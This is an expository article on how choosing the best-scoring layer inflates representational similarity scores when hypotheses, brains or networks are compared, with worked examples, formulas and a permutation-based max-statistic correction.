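# Picking the best-matching layer when comparing hypotheses about deep networks

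## How a hypothesis is scored against a network, and where the choice of layer enters

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems, or a system and a hypothesis, through the distances between each one's responses to the same set of stimuli. It comes from neuroscience, and researchers now also use it to study what artificial neural networks represent. Its main advantage is that it doesn't require matching the parts of one system to the parts of another. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) point out in *Representational geometry* that comparing activity patterns directly would require a rule for pairing, for example, single neurons with network units, and that such rules are hard to establish. RSA avoids this problem because a table of distances among stimuli has the same rows and columns whatever system it describes.

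A deep network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. In a language model, every layer holds one such list for each token (a word or a piece of a word), so the network has no single representation of a sentence. A researcher can choose one location, meaning a layer together with a token position or a rule for averaging over tokens, or try many locations and keep the highest score that a hypothesis or network reaches, called its best-layer score.

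### From stimuli to a score

A researcher can put the numbers 3, 8, 10 and 16 into the same sentence, one at a time, and run the four sentences (the stimuli) through a language model. At one location, such as the number's token at layer 5, the model produces a list of activations for each sentence. The researcher then computes a distance between each pair of lists, often the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Four stimuli make six pairs, and the six distances fill a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a table of the distances between the responses to every pair of stimuli.

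A hypothesis is also expressed as a table of distances, the hypothesis RDM, which the researcher fills in with predictions before looking at the activations. For example, if the model sorts numbers by how many digits they have, the predicted distance is 0 between two numbers of the same length and 1 otherwise. If it instead arranges numbers by size, the predicted distance is the difference between them. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) tested both hypotheses on real models, along with a logarithmic distance and two mixtures. The network distances below are made up to keep the arithmetic short.

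| Pair | Category hypothesis | Magnitude hypothesis | Network, layer 5 | Network, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 0 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 3 and 10 | 1 | 7 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 3 and 16 | 1 | 13 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 8 and 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 8 and 16 | 1 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 10 and 16 | 0 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The score is a rank correlation between a hypothesis column and a network column. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend ranks because they prefer to assume only that a hypothesis predicts the order of the distances, not that predicted and measured distances are linearly related. Spearman's ρ is the correlation between the ranks of the distances in the two columns. When no two distances in a column tie, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two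 ranks. At layer 5, the network's ranking differs from the magnitude hypothesis's only in whether 3 and 10 are closer together than 8 and 16, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.94. The category hypothesis scores 0.41 at the same layer. At layer 20, the category hypothesis scores higher, with 0.83 against 0.31 for magnitude.

Layer 20 fits the category hypothesis as well as any layer could, since both same-length pairs have smaller distances than all four mixed pairs. Its score is only 0.83 because the hypothesis has two distinct values and the network has six. Nili and colleagues advise using Kendall's tau-a when some hypotheses predict ties and others make finer predictions, because Spearman's ρ is more likely to rank a simplified hypothesis with ties above the true one. Tau-a counts the comparisons between two distances on which both columns agree, subtracts the number on which they disagree, and divides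 the result by the total number of comparisons. For the category hypothesis at layer 20, tau-a is 8/15, or 0.53.

Taking the highest ρ across layers for each hypothesis gives 0.94 for magnitude, at layer 5, and 0.83 for category, at layer 20, so magnitude ranks higher. Comparing the two only at layer 20 would reverse the ranking.

### How many scores one hypothesis gets

Researchers usually search far more than two layers. If a model has 32 layers and each can be read in three places (the number's own token, the last token of the sentence, and the average over all tokens), there are 96 locations to search. Using both cosine and Euclidean distance gives 192 scores per hypothesis, and a best-layer comparison keeps only one of them.

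Cacioli's study compares five hypothesis RDMs for the numbers 4 to 20 with activations from every layer of six language models, averaging the activations over four sentences and using both distance measures. In the instruction-trained Llama-3-8B, the logarithmic hypothesis reaches a maximum score of 0.921 across the layers. Adding a fixed extra distance between one-digit and two-digit numbers raises the maximum to 0.940. Cacioli also compares the two hypotheses layer by layer, so the conclusion does not depend on those maxima. If it did, it would rest on a gap of 0.019, which an advantage of 0.02 from the search over layers alone would be enough to produce.

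### Three comparisons that use a best-layer score

The word "hypothesis" means different things in different parts of this literature, and evidence about best-layer scores comes from all of them.

In the example above, rival hypotheses compete over one network, and each hypothesis is a table of predicted distances. An early study of this type is Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, on the language model BERT. They asked whether BERT's activations for a verb carry more information about the verb's subject than about another noun nearby. Their sentences followed templates such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly", where "cars" stands closer to the verb but "doctors" is its subject. They built the competing predictions out of GloVe vectors, a fixed list of numbers for each word that takes no account of the sentence around it:

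- the subject hypothesis joined the vector of the verb to that of its subject;
- the non-argument hypothesis joined the verb to the other noun;
- a null hypothesis joined the verb to a random noun from outside the sentence.

Lepori and McCoy then drew 200 sentences at a time, computed the distances between the vectors in each of the four sets (BERT's and the three hypotheses'), and correlated BERT's distances with those of each hypothesis. They repeated this 100 times and ran a sign test on the differences between the correlations. The subject hypothesis scored 0.524, the non-argument hypothesis 0.478 and the null hypothesis 0.440. In sentences with a relative clause ("The doctors that…"), the scores were 0.667, 0.651 and 0.600. All the differences were significant.

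Lepori and McCoy used only BERT's last layer rather than searching for the best one, because earlier work had found that BERT's activations depend more on context in higher layers, and they were studying context. They also disregarded the absolute size of the scores, since no one expects a verb's activations to consist of half verb and half subject. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, also interpret their scores relative to one another. One of their hypothesis RDMs puts words of the same part of speech at distance 0 and all other pairs at distance 1, and they treat its correlation with the network as informative only when compared with other correlations. When only differences between scores matter, searching for the best layer is a problem only if it raises one hypothesis's score more than its rival's.

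In neuroscience studies, the brain is instead the fixed target, and each network is a hypothesis about how the brain processes its input. A network has many layers, so researchers must decide which one should represent it. Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, avoided this decision. They showed 118 photographs to 15 people and to an eight-layer network, computed an RDM for each layer, and reported all eight. To compare networks with different training, they joined the activations of each network's layers into one list and computed a single RDM from it.

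A third body of work compares two networks with each other, without a hypothesis RDM or brain data. The hypothesis is that both networks arrange the same inputs in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a common representation as they grow, even when one handles images and the other text. As part of their evidence, they gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models.

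RSA works for such pairs too, but two other scores are more common in the evidence on layer search. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) is the fraction of a stimulus's nearest neighbours that two representations share, averaged over all stimuli. If a picture's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model have three items in common, that stimulus scores 0.3. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of activations using all pairwise similarities among the stimuli. Its linear form is ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where X and Y hold the two sets of activations, with one row per stimulus and each column's mean subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

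The search is widest when comparing two networks, because any layer of one may match any layer of the other. A network with 32 layers and one with 24 offer 768 pairs. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) say that the practice of scoring many such pairs and reporting the maximum is widespread, and they list the study by Huh and colleagues as one example.

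### Where the convention comes from, and the case for it

In *Brain-Score*, a common point of reference for brain comparisons, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) ranked dozens of image-recognition networks by their similarity to the primate visual system. They used regression rather than RSA. They fitted a regression from a layer's activations to the responses of neurons in two areas of the macaque brain, V4 and IT, and measured how well it predicted responses to images not used in the fit. They chose a set of layers from each network by hand, tested all of them on both areas, and reported "the score of the best layer per region".

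For one network in that ranking, CORnet-S, Schrimpf and colleagues used the network's predetermined mapping from its parts to brain areas instead of picking the best-scoring layer. CORnet-S finished second with an overall score of 0.544, between DenseNet-169 (0.549) and ResNet-101 (0.542), which were both scored using their best layers.

The convention is still in use. *Local learning is all you need* (October 2026) compares networks that learn by predicting their own input with human brain scans. As a check on its main analysis, it takes the maximum Spearman correlation over all layers and time steps, separately for each person and brain region.

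Picking the best-matching layer makes sense because researchers usually don't know in advance where in a network a feature will appear, and the place differs between networks. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) searches each of several language models for the layer that best separates eight types of abstract pattern, using a hypothesis RDM with 0 within a type and 1 between types. The best layer lies on average 47.5% of the way through the model, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. In a model with 32 layers, one standard deviation either side of the average runs from about layer 11 to layer 19. Always reading the middle layer would therefore miss the best layer by four layers or more in many models.

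The other argument for using each network's best layer is fairness, since a low score from a badly chosen layer would reflect the researcher's choice more than the model. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, compare language models with between 16 and 36 layers. Layer 12 is three quarters of the way through the shallowest model but a third of the way through the deepest, so comparing models at the same layer number would mean little. They instead report each model's best layer, which they justify as a fair comparison across depths. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) defends the same choice, arguing that layers differ in how abstract their representations are and that every model should be compared with the brain at its most brain-like layer.

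These arguments justify looking at every layer, but they do not by themselves justify reporting the maximum score from the same data used to pick the layer. Gröger and colleagues object that a maximum over many comparisons is inflated even between unrelated networks, and that the inflation grows with the number of layers, which would favour the 36-layer model over the 16-layer one. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) searches across layers without reusing the data, by picking each network's layer on one set of images and reporting its score on another.

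### "Somewhere in the network" and "at this layer"

A best-layer score is used to test whether a match exists at any layer. Gröger and colleagues give the typical form of the claim as "there exists a layer in A that matches some layer in B". Researchers often want to know just that. For example, if the question is whether a language model represents the size of numbers at all, a strong match at any layer is enough, provided it is stronger than an equally broad search would find by chance.

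Lepori and McCoy, by contrast, make a claim about a particular layer, BERT's last, which they specified beforehand. The claim would still hold if the non-argument noun dominated at layer 4. Claims like this matter when the argument depends on the layer, for instance because a brain area is supposed to correspond to an early stage of processing, or because someone plans to intervene on that layer's activations.

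Comparing two hypotheses by their best-layer scores establishes neither sort of claim about them. In the example with four numbers, the maxima show that magnitude fits its best layer better than category fits its own. Both hypotheses may well be right, each about a different layer.

The gap between the two readings can be large. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares small image networks, which differ in how they learn, with human brain scans. It assigns a layer to each brain area in advance on anatomical grounds, then checks what the best layer would have given. For V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the assigned layer is an early one. A network with random weights scores 0.053 there, but 0.102 at a late layer that reduces the whole image to 512 numbers. The order of two trained networks also changes. Predictive coding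 scores 0.012 and feedback alignment 0.009 at the assigned layer, but at the best layer they score 0.015 and 0.020. These are tiny correlations without error bars, so the swap is weak evidence about the two learning rules. But the late layer is an implausible counterpart to V1, and the paper concludes that best-layer scores can mislead when layers differ in size.

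## Theory: why a maximum over layers raises scores and can reverse a ranking

A score computed from a limited set of stimuli always contains some error. A hypothesis that correlates 0.20 with layer 14 on one set of 50 sentences might correlate 0.16 or 0.23 on another. The simplest model treats each observed score as the true score, which unlimited stimuli would give, plus noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noise is as likely to lower as to raise the score of a layer chosen in advance, but the highest of many scores usually comes from a layer where the noise was positive.

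### The expected maximum over equally good layers

Suppose that a hypothesis has the same true score s at all L layers, and that the noise is normal and independent from layer to layer. The highest score lies below some value x only if all L scores do. If one score lies below x with probability F(x), the maximum does so with probability F(x)ᴸ. Averaging over this distribution gives

E[best-layer score] = s + σ · m(L),

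where m(L) is the average of the highest of L draws from a standard normal distribution. For two layers, m is 1/√π, or 0.56. Exact formulas exist for up to five layers, and larger searches need numerical integration.

| Locations searched | m(L) | Inflation if σ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.017 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.049 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.062 |
| 80 | 2.43 | 0.073 |
| 192 | 2.73 | 0.082 |
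| 768 | 3.16 | 0.095 |

The last two rows match the largest searches in the previous section. Most of the inflation comes from the first dozen locations, and going from 12 layers to 80 adds only 0.8σ.

### A bound that does not need independence

Real layers are not independent, since each one computes its activations from those of the layer before. Gröger and colleagues therefore derive an upper bound that holds however the scores depend on one another. They assume that all M scores in the search have a common mean μ, and that each exceeds μ by t or more with probability at most exp(−t²/2σ²), which is true of normal noise. The probability that at least one of the M scores does so can't be larger than the sum of the separate probabilities, M · exp(−t²/2σ²). Integrating this over t gives

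E[maximum] ≤ μ + σ√(2 log M) + σ/√(2 log M),

with natural logarithms. For M ≥ 2 the right-hand side is at most μ + 3σ√(log M), the form in which Gröger and colleagues state the result.

The bound is loose. For 32 scores, the simplified form allows an inflation of 5.6σ and the longer form 3.0σ, while independent normal scores give 2.07σ. The bound would also hold if all 32 layers were identical and the search inflated nothing, so it doesn't prove on its own that deeper networks get larger inflation. Gröger and colleagues argue separately that correlations between neighbouring layers reduce the effective number of comparisons, but that inflation still grows with the size of the search in typical work.

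Using the bound also requires a realistic σ. For a score with a fixed range, the assumption holds with σ equal to half the range, which is 0.5 for CKA. With 32 comparisons, even the longer form of the bound would then allow a maximum 1.5 above the mean, which is no constraint because CKA only ranges from 0 to 1.

### How correlation between layers reduces the inflation

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a small example of the effect of correlation between errors. Two options are equally good, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the option that looks better tends to be overrated. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high only half the time, and choosing the higher one does not raise the estimate on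 average.

For L layers, suppose that the noise at every pair of layers has the same correlation ρ. The noise at layer i is then σ(√ρ · Z + √(1−ρ) · Eᵢ), where Z is common to all layers, each Eᵢ belongs to one layer, and all of them are independent standard normal variables. Z moves every layer up or down together and averages zero, so it doesn't affect the expected maximum. Only the second part does:

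E[best-layer score] = s + σ · √(1−ρ) · m(L).

With two layers the inflation is σ√((1−ρ)/π), which matches the exact formula in Finch (2019), *Moments of Maximum*. With ρ = 0.9 the multiplier √(1−ρ) is 0.32, so the inflation over 32 layers falls from 2.07σ at ρ = 0 to 0.65σ.

Equal correlation between all pairs is a generous assumption, because the first and last layers of a network usually have much less in common than two neighbours. Finch also treats a sequence in which the correlation is ρ between neighbours, ρ² at two steps, and so on. With ρ = 0.9 and three layers, the inflation is 0.30σ, close to the 0.27σ for equal correlation. Over 32 layers, the correlation between the first and the last falls to 0.04, and the inflation is roughly 1.4σ, twice the figure for equal correlation. Finch cites a theorem by Berman that in a very long sequence of this kind, the maximum behaves as if the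 terms were independent, whatever the value of ρ. A high correlation between neighbouring layers is therefore weak evidence that the inflation is small, because the inflation depends on how strongly the errors are correlated across the whole range of layers where the hypothesis scores well.

### How the worse hypothesis wins

Suppose that at each of 32 layers, hypothesis A has a true score of 0.20 and noise of 0.02, while hypothesis B has a true score of 0.17 and noise of 0.05. If the noise is independent across layers, A's expected best-layer score is 0.20 + 0.02 × 2.07 = 0.241, and B's is 0.17 + 0.05 × 2.07 = 0.274. B scores higher because its noise is larger, even though A is the better hypothesis at every layer.

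If taking the maximum over layers raises each expected score by k standard deviations, B's expected maximum exceeds A's when (0.05 − 0.02)k > 0.03, or k > 1. If every pair of layers has the same correlation ρ, then k = 2.07√(1−ρ), which falls below 1 when ρ exceeds about 0.77. At ρ = 0.9, the expected maxima are 0.213 for A and 0.203 for B, so the ranking is correct again. If the correlation is instead 0.9 between neighbouring layers and falls with distance, k is about 1.4 and B leads.

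The last column below gives the probability that a single study would get the answer wrong, which expected values don't show. The calculation assumes that A's errors are independent of B's.

| Search | A's expected score | B's expected score | Chance that B ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, fixed in advance | 0.200 | 0.170 | 29% |
| 32 independent layers | 0.241 | 0.274 | 90% |
| 32 layers, correlation 0.9 between all pairs | 0.213 | 0.203 | 42% |
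| 32 layers, correlation 0.9 between neighbours, falling with distance | about 0.23 | about 0.24 | about 60% |

Even in the third row, where the order is right on average, the search raises the chance of a wrong ranking from 29% to 42%. The exact percentages would differ in a real study, where both hypotheses are tested on the same activations and share some of their errors.

More data helps slowly. If noise falls as the inverse square root of the number of stimuli, quadrupling the stimuli would halve both noise levels. With independent layers, the expected maxima would then be 0.221 for A and 0.222 for B, which is still no basis for choosing A.

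### Why one hypothesis is noisier than another

The scores of rival hypotheses can differ in how noisy they are, even though the hypotheses are usually tested on the same activations and stimuli. For example, one hypothesis may make predictions for only some of the stimuli, so its score is based on less data. More often, the difference comes from the pattern of distances in the hypothesis RDM.

Fifty stimuli form 1,225 pairs, but each stimulus appears in 49 of them. If the network treats one sentence oddly, 49 distances change at once. How much this affects the score depends on whether the hypothesis also singles out particular stimuli as far from everything else. For scores with no true match behind them, obtained by shuffling which stimulus goes with which response, the variance has an exact formula:

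σ² = f_H · f_N / (n − 1) + (1 − f_H)(1 − f_N) / (n(n − 3)/2).

Here n is the number of stimuli, f_H is the share of the variance in the hypothesis's distances that comes from some stimuli being farther from the others on average, and f_N is the same share for the network. The formula holds for an ordinary correlation, and for Spearman's ρ if both shares are computed on the ranks. The first term shrinks only as 1/n, while the second shrinks roughly as 1/n².

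For example, with 50 stimuli and a network with f_N = 0.3, a hypothesis that divides the stimuli into two categories of 25 has f_H = 0 and σ = 0.024, because every stimulus has the same average distance to the others. If the categories instead have 5 and 45 members, each of the five is far from nearly all the other stimuli, so f_H is 0.82 and σ is 0.071. The second hypothesis is about three times as noisy because its score depends heavily on five stimuli. If the noise is normal and independent across 32 layers, noise alone would raise the second hypothesis's best score by 0.15, compared with 0.05 for the balanced hypothesis.

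The number of stimuli matters more for some hypotheses than for others. Cutting the balanced example from 50 stimuli to 20 raises σ from 0.024 to 0.064. If f_H is large, the first term dominates and σ grows by a factor closer to √(50/20), or about 1.6. The formula doesn't cover noise around a real match, which also depends on how consistently the match holds across stimuli. A hypothesis that relies on a few stimuli is vulnerable to that noise too.

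A hypothesis with few categories, or few distinct distances, can also have skewed shuffled scores, which raise the expected maximum even if σ stays the same. For example, a hypothesis with two equal categories tests for a single division of the stimuli. If the network's distances mostly reflect one direction of variation, the shuffled score behaves like the square of a normal variable, which is usually small and occasionally very large. The expected maximum over 32 independent layers is then about 3.3σ above the mean, compared with 2.07σ for normally distributed scores. Scores are less skewed when the hypothesis has many categories or graded distances, or when the network's variation is spread over many directions.

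Fitted parameters also increase the inflation. If a researcher combines several predicted RDMs and refits their weights at each layer, each layer's score is already the highest over all possible weights. A single fixed prediction unrelated to the network has an average correlation of zero. The best-weighted combination of five unrelated predictions, each with noise σ, averages about 2.1σ at one layer and more than 3.5σ after a search over 32 independent layers. In Brain-Score, Schrimpf and colleagues avoided the inflation from fitting weights by testing each regression on new images, but they still picked the layer by its score.

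Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, show how strongly extra parameters can distort model selection. They trained two versions of the same classifier on 13 datasets, one with a single scale setting for all input features and a more flexible one with a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so its best possible performance is at least as good. For each version, they chose the settings that minimised an error estimated by leaving out one training example at a time. The flexible version had a lower estimated error on 11 of the 13 datasets but a higher test error on 10 of them. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training examples and 13 features, its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version.

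### When the inflation cancels, and when it doesn't

The expected difference between two best-layer scores is

(s_A − s_B) + (σ_A · k_A − σ_B · k_B),

where s is a hypothesis's highest true score and k is its inflation in standard deviations. If both hypotheses have the same noise and the same inflation, the second bracket is zero and the difference is unbiased, even though both scores are too high. Hypotheses built in the same way come closest to this. Lepori and McCoy's three hypotheses about BERT, for instance, differed only in the noun they paired with the verb. A search over layers would probably have raised their scores by similar amounts.

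The inflation doesn't cancel if one hypothesis gets a wider search. Suppose a researcher tests a favoured hypothesis at all 192 combinations of layer, reading position and distance measure, but tests its rival at only 32 layers, with the standard settings. If the scores are independent with σ = 0.03, the favoured hypothesis gains 0.66σ over its rival, or 0.02, which is about the size of the gap between the two best hypotheses in Cacioli's study of numbers. Correlation between settings would make the gain smaller. When each network is a hypothesis about the brain, the deeper network gets a wider search because it has more layers, and a 36-layer model gains 0.35σ over a 16-layer one.

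Differences in noise often matter more than differences in the number of layers. Doubling the number of layers from 16 to 32 adds 0.3σ to the inflation, whereas doubling σ doubles the inflation.

Inflation is also smaller when one layer is clearly better than the rest, because noise rarely lifts another layer above it and that layer's own score is right on average. *Maximizing the expected range from dependent observations under mean-variance information* (2014) gives a bound for two layers that holds for any noise distribution. If the noise in both layers has standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, and their true scores differ by g, the expected maximum exceeds the better true score by at most ½(√(g² + 2σ²(1−ρ)) − g). With σ = 0.05 and uncorrelated noise, the bound is 0.035 for two equally good layers but only 0.006 if one is better by 0.2. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the 0.006 to 0.0006.

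A sharp peak can therefore put a correct hypothesis at a disadvantage even when the noise is equal. Suppose that A has a true score of 0.20 at one layer and 0.05 at the other 31, while B has 0.17 at every layer, and that both have independent noise of 0.03 at each layer. A's expected best-layer score stays at 0.20, because its other layers score too low to affect the maximum. B's rises to 0.232, because noise can raise the maximum at any of its 32 layers. B's flatter profile therefore gives it the higher expected score, although A has the highest true score at any layer. If the noise has a correlation of 0.9 between all pairs of layers, B's expected score drops to 0.19 and A leads.

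### The optimizer's curse

The same problem arises in decision analysis when someone estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen project's true value tends to fall below its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. With equally good projects and independent normal errors, the average shortfall is the quantity m(L) above, which is 0.85 standard deviations of the error for three projects and 1.54 for ten.

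The general result needs neither normal noise nor independence, and Ben-Haim gives a short proof. Write V for an estimate and μ for the true value, and let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

Vᵢ − μᵢ ≥ Vᵢ − μⱼ ≥ Vⱼ − μⱼ.

The first step holds because μⱼ is the largest true value, and the second because Vᵢ is the largest estimate. The last expression averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, so the average disappointment can't be negative.

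Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are evenly spaced, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in the original simulation. With a spacing of one standard deviation, the average disappointment, meaning the winning estimate minus the true value of the option picked, is 0.54 standard deviations rather than the 0.22 first reported. The decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The average disappointment falls to 0.21 at a spacing of two and 0.07 at a spacing of three. For a best-layer score, it is often more relevant to compare the maximum with the true score of the best layer. That excess shrinks faster, to about 0.23 standard deviations at a spacing of one and 0.05 at a spacing of two.

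Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy. Before comparing the estimates, the analyst pulls each one towards a prior expectation, and pulls the noisier ones further. According to a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a second paper used the same kind of analysis a year later and received almost no attention.

In the example with A and B, suppose that true scores have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The Bayesian estimate then keeps 86% of an observed score's distance from 0.10 if the noise is 0.02, and 50% if the noise is 0.05. The expected maxima over 32 independent layers shrink from 0.241 to 0.22 for A and from 0.274 to 0.19 for B, which restores the right order. But if the researcher believes that true scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, the same calculation leaves B ahead, at 0.26 against 0.24. Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy requires someone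 to supply these distributions, and researchers comparing hypotheses about a new network rarely have a good basis for them.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

A brain scan typically has around 100,000 small volumes called voxels, so there are far more places to search than in a network's layers. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, use the term "double dipping" for selecting part of a dataset and then analysing that part with the same data. They found that 42% of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 contained at least one analysis whose results were not independent of the selection. They didn't conclude that all of these papers were wrong, since the distortion may be small or may not affect the main claim.

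Kriegeskorte and colleagues' first demonstration used scans of people judging either whether pictured objects were animate or whether they were pleasant. They used all the data to select the voxels that distinguished between any two conditions, then trained a classifier on half of the scanning runs and tested it on the other half. It identified both the type of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they selected the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the type of object. Splitting the data for the classifier had not prevented the inflated accuracy, because the voxel selection had already used both halves.

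Another of their simulations resembles a common shortcut with layers, in which a researcher finds the layer where hypothesis A fits best and compares A with B there. They simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B, but not to condition D. To locate the region, they selected voxels that responded more to A than to D. In the selected voxels, the response to A appeared stronger than the response to B. A test for that difference at the 5% level was significant in 20 of 100 simulations, although the true responses were equal. Choosing the layer by A's score has a similar effect, because it favours layers where noise raises that score.

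Kriegeskorte and colleagues show in their supplement that a selection rule which treats two conditions alike can still favour the noisier one. Suppose a researcher selects voxels by the sum of their responses to A and B, and B has fewer measurements. B's average is then noisier, so the selected voxels will more often have large positive errors for B than for A, which biases a later comparison towards B. The reversal in the example above happens the same way, with layers in place of voxels.

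### Over-fitting in model selection

Cawley and Talbot's work on machine-learning methods challenges the fairness argument for best-layer scores. When researchers tune and evaluate each method on overlapping data, the bias depends on the method and favours those more prone to over-fitting during tuning. Using the same procedure for every method therefore doesn't make the comparison fair, even if the researchers admit that all their scores are somewhat too high.

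Cawley and Talbot also argue that low variance matters at least as much in a selection criterion as being unbiased, or right on average. They illustrate this with an unbiased criterion whose best setting varies widely from sample to sample, and a biased but steadier one whose best setting stays close to the true optimum. The steadier criterion makes better choices, although its value at the chosen setting is a poor estimate of performance. By the same reasoning, a best-layer score is used both to choose a layer, which requires a stable score, and to estimate how well the hypothesis fits there, which requires an unbiased one.

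## Simulations with unrelated networks, and the max-statistic correction

The formulas for the expected maximum require the noise at each layer and the correlations between layers, and researchers rarely know either. They can instead shuffle which response goes with which stimulus. This removes any true match, so the best score across layers is then due to chance. The max-statistic correction repeats the shuffle many times and compares the observed best-layer score with the best score from each shuffle.

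### A search over two random networks

Gröger and colleagues tested the correction on two unrelated synthetic networks, each with up to 128 layers of independent random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The layers had eight times as many dimensions as there were stimuli, which matches the widest models in their comparison of vision and language networks. They computed linear CKA for every pair of layers across the two networks, up to 16,384 pairs, and kept the highest value. This value rose with depth, while the corrected score stayed level.

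Most of the raw score in this simulation comes from the width of the layers. The project page by Gröger and colleagues gives the average CKA for a single pair as about d/(d + n − 1), for independent normal activations with n stimuli and d dimensions. That is 0.89 when d is eight times n. CKA counts each stimulus's similarity to itself along with its similarity to the others. When there are many more dimensions than stimuli, random activations for different stimuli hardly resemble one another, so the self-similarities dominate in both networks and raise the CKA between them.

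Searching for the best pair adds much less. With 128 stimuli and 1,024 dimensions, the CKA of one pair has a standard deviation of about 0.0016, so the best of 16,384 pairs should exceed the average by less than 0.01. Searching matters more when there are few stimuli. With 20 stimuli and 160 dimensions, searching 16,384 pairs would add about 0.04. An interactive figure on the project page shows the search adding 0.156 with 128 stimuli and about 256 dimensions, but it uses the loose square-root-of-log bound. With independent layers of that size, the search would add less than 0.02 even over 16,384 pairs.

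Gröger and colleagues also measured how often the method finds a match between single pairs of unrelated representations. With 200 shuffles and between 128 and 4,096 samples, the error rate stayed at or below the intended 5%. When they planted a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. The error-rate guarantee for a search over many layers comes from a proof.

### The correction step by step

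To compare two networks, A and B, a researcher does the following:

1. Score every pair of layers on the real data and keep the highest score, T.
2. Draw one random reordering of the stimuli.
3. Apply that reordering to every layer of network B and leave network A as it is.
4. Recompute the scores for all pairs of layers and keep the highest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new reorderings until there are K shuffled maxima.

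If b of the shuffled maxima are at least as high as T, the p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(K + 1).

For example, if 12 of 999 shuffled maxima reach the observed score, p is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

The rescaled score uses a threshold τ. For a test at the 5% level with 999 shuffles, the researcher sorts the observed maximum together with the 999 shuffled ones, and τ is the 950th smallest of the 1,000 values. The rescaled score is then

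(T − τ)/(s_max − τ), or 0 if T is below τ,

where s_max is the highest value the score can take. If the best CKA is 0.93 and the threshold is 0.90, the rescaled score is 0.03/0.10, or 0.3.

The p-value is valid because, if the two networks are unrelated, the real pairing of stimuli is one more random pairing. The observed maximum is then equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 values, so it has at most a 5% chance of landing in the top 5%. This argument doesn't require normally distributed noise or independent layers. It also works for other summaries, such as the average of the five highest scores, as long as the researcher computes the same summary in every shuffle.

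With K shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), or about 0.005 for 200 shuffles. Gröger and colleagues find 200 enough for a stable threshold and recommend 1,000 to 10,000 for a paper's main results. Shuffling takes little compute for scores based on distances or similarities between stimuli, because each shuffle only rearranges an existing table. On an ordinary graphics card from 2017, 200 shuffles of linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers. At that speed, the 768 pairs from a 32-layer and a 24-layer network would take about 15 seconds.

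### Why one shuffle must serve every layer

If a network represents a sentence unusually at layer 14, it probably does so at layer 15 too, so a chance match at one layer tends to come with chance matches at neighbouring layers. Applying the same shuffle to every layer preserves this dependence, because it keeps the layers aligned with one another and breaks only their link to the other network.

Shuffling each layer separately would make the layers' shuffled scores independent, and their maximum would be too high. Suppose there are 32 layers, shuffled scores are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.9. The correct 5% threshold for the maximum is then about 2.2σ. Separate shuffles would give a threshold of 2.9σ, which lowers the false-positive rate to about 1% but makes the test miss real matches that score between the two thresholds.

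### Why correcting each layer first is not enough

A researcher might instead compute a separate threshold for each layer, subtract it from that layer's score, and take the maximum of the corrected scores. Gröger and colleagues included this variant in their simulation, and its scores still rose with depth.

Each threshold allows a 5% error rate at one layer. In a search over 16,384 unrelated pairs, about 819 would pass by chance, and taking the maximum picks the most extreme of them. With 32 independent layers, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. If every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.9, that chance is still about 15%. A single-layer threshold is therefore valid only for a layer chosen in advance.

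### Origins in multiple testing and brain imaging

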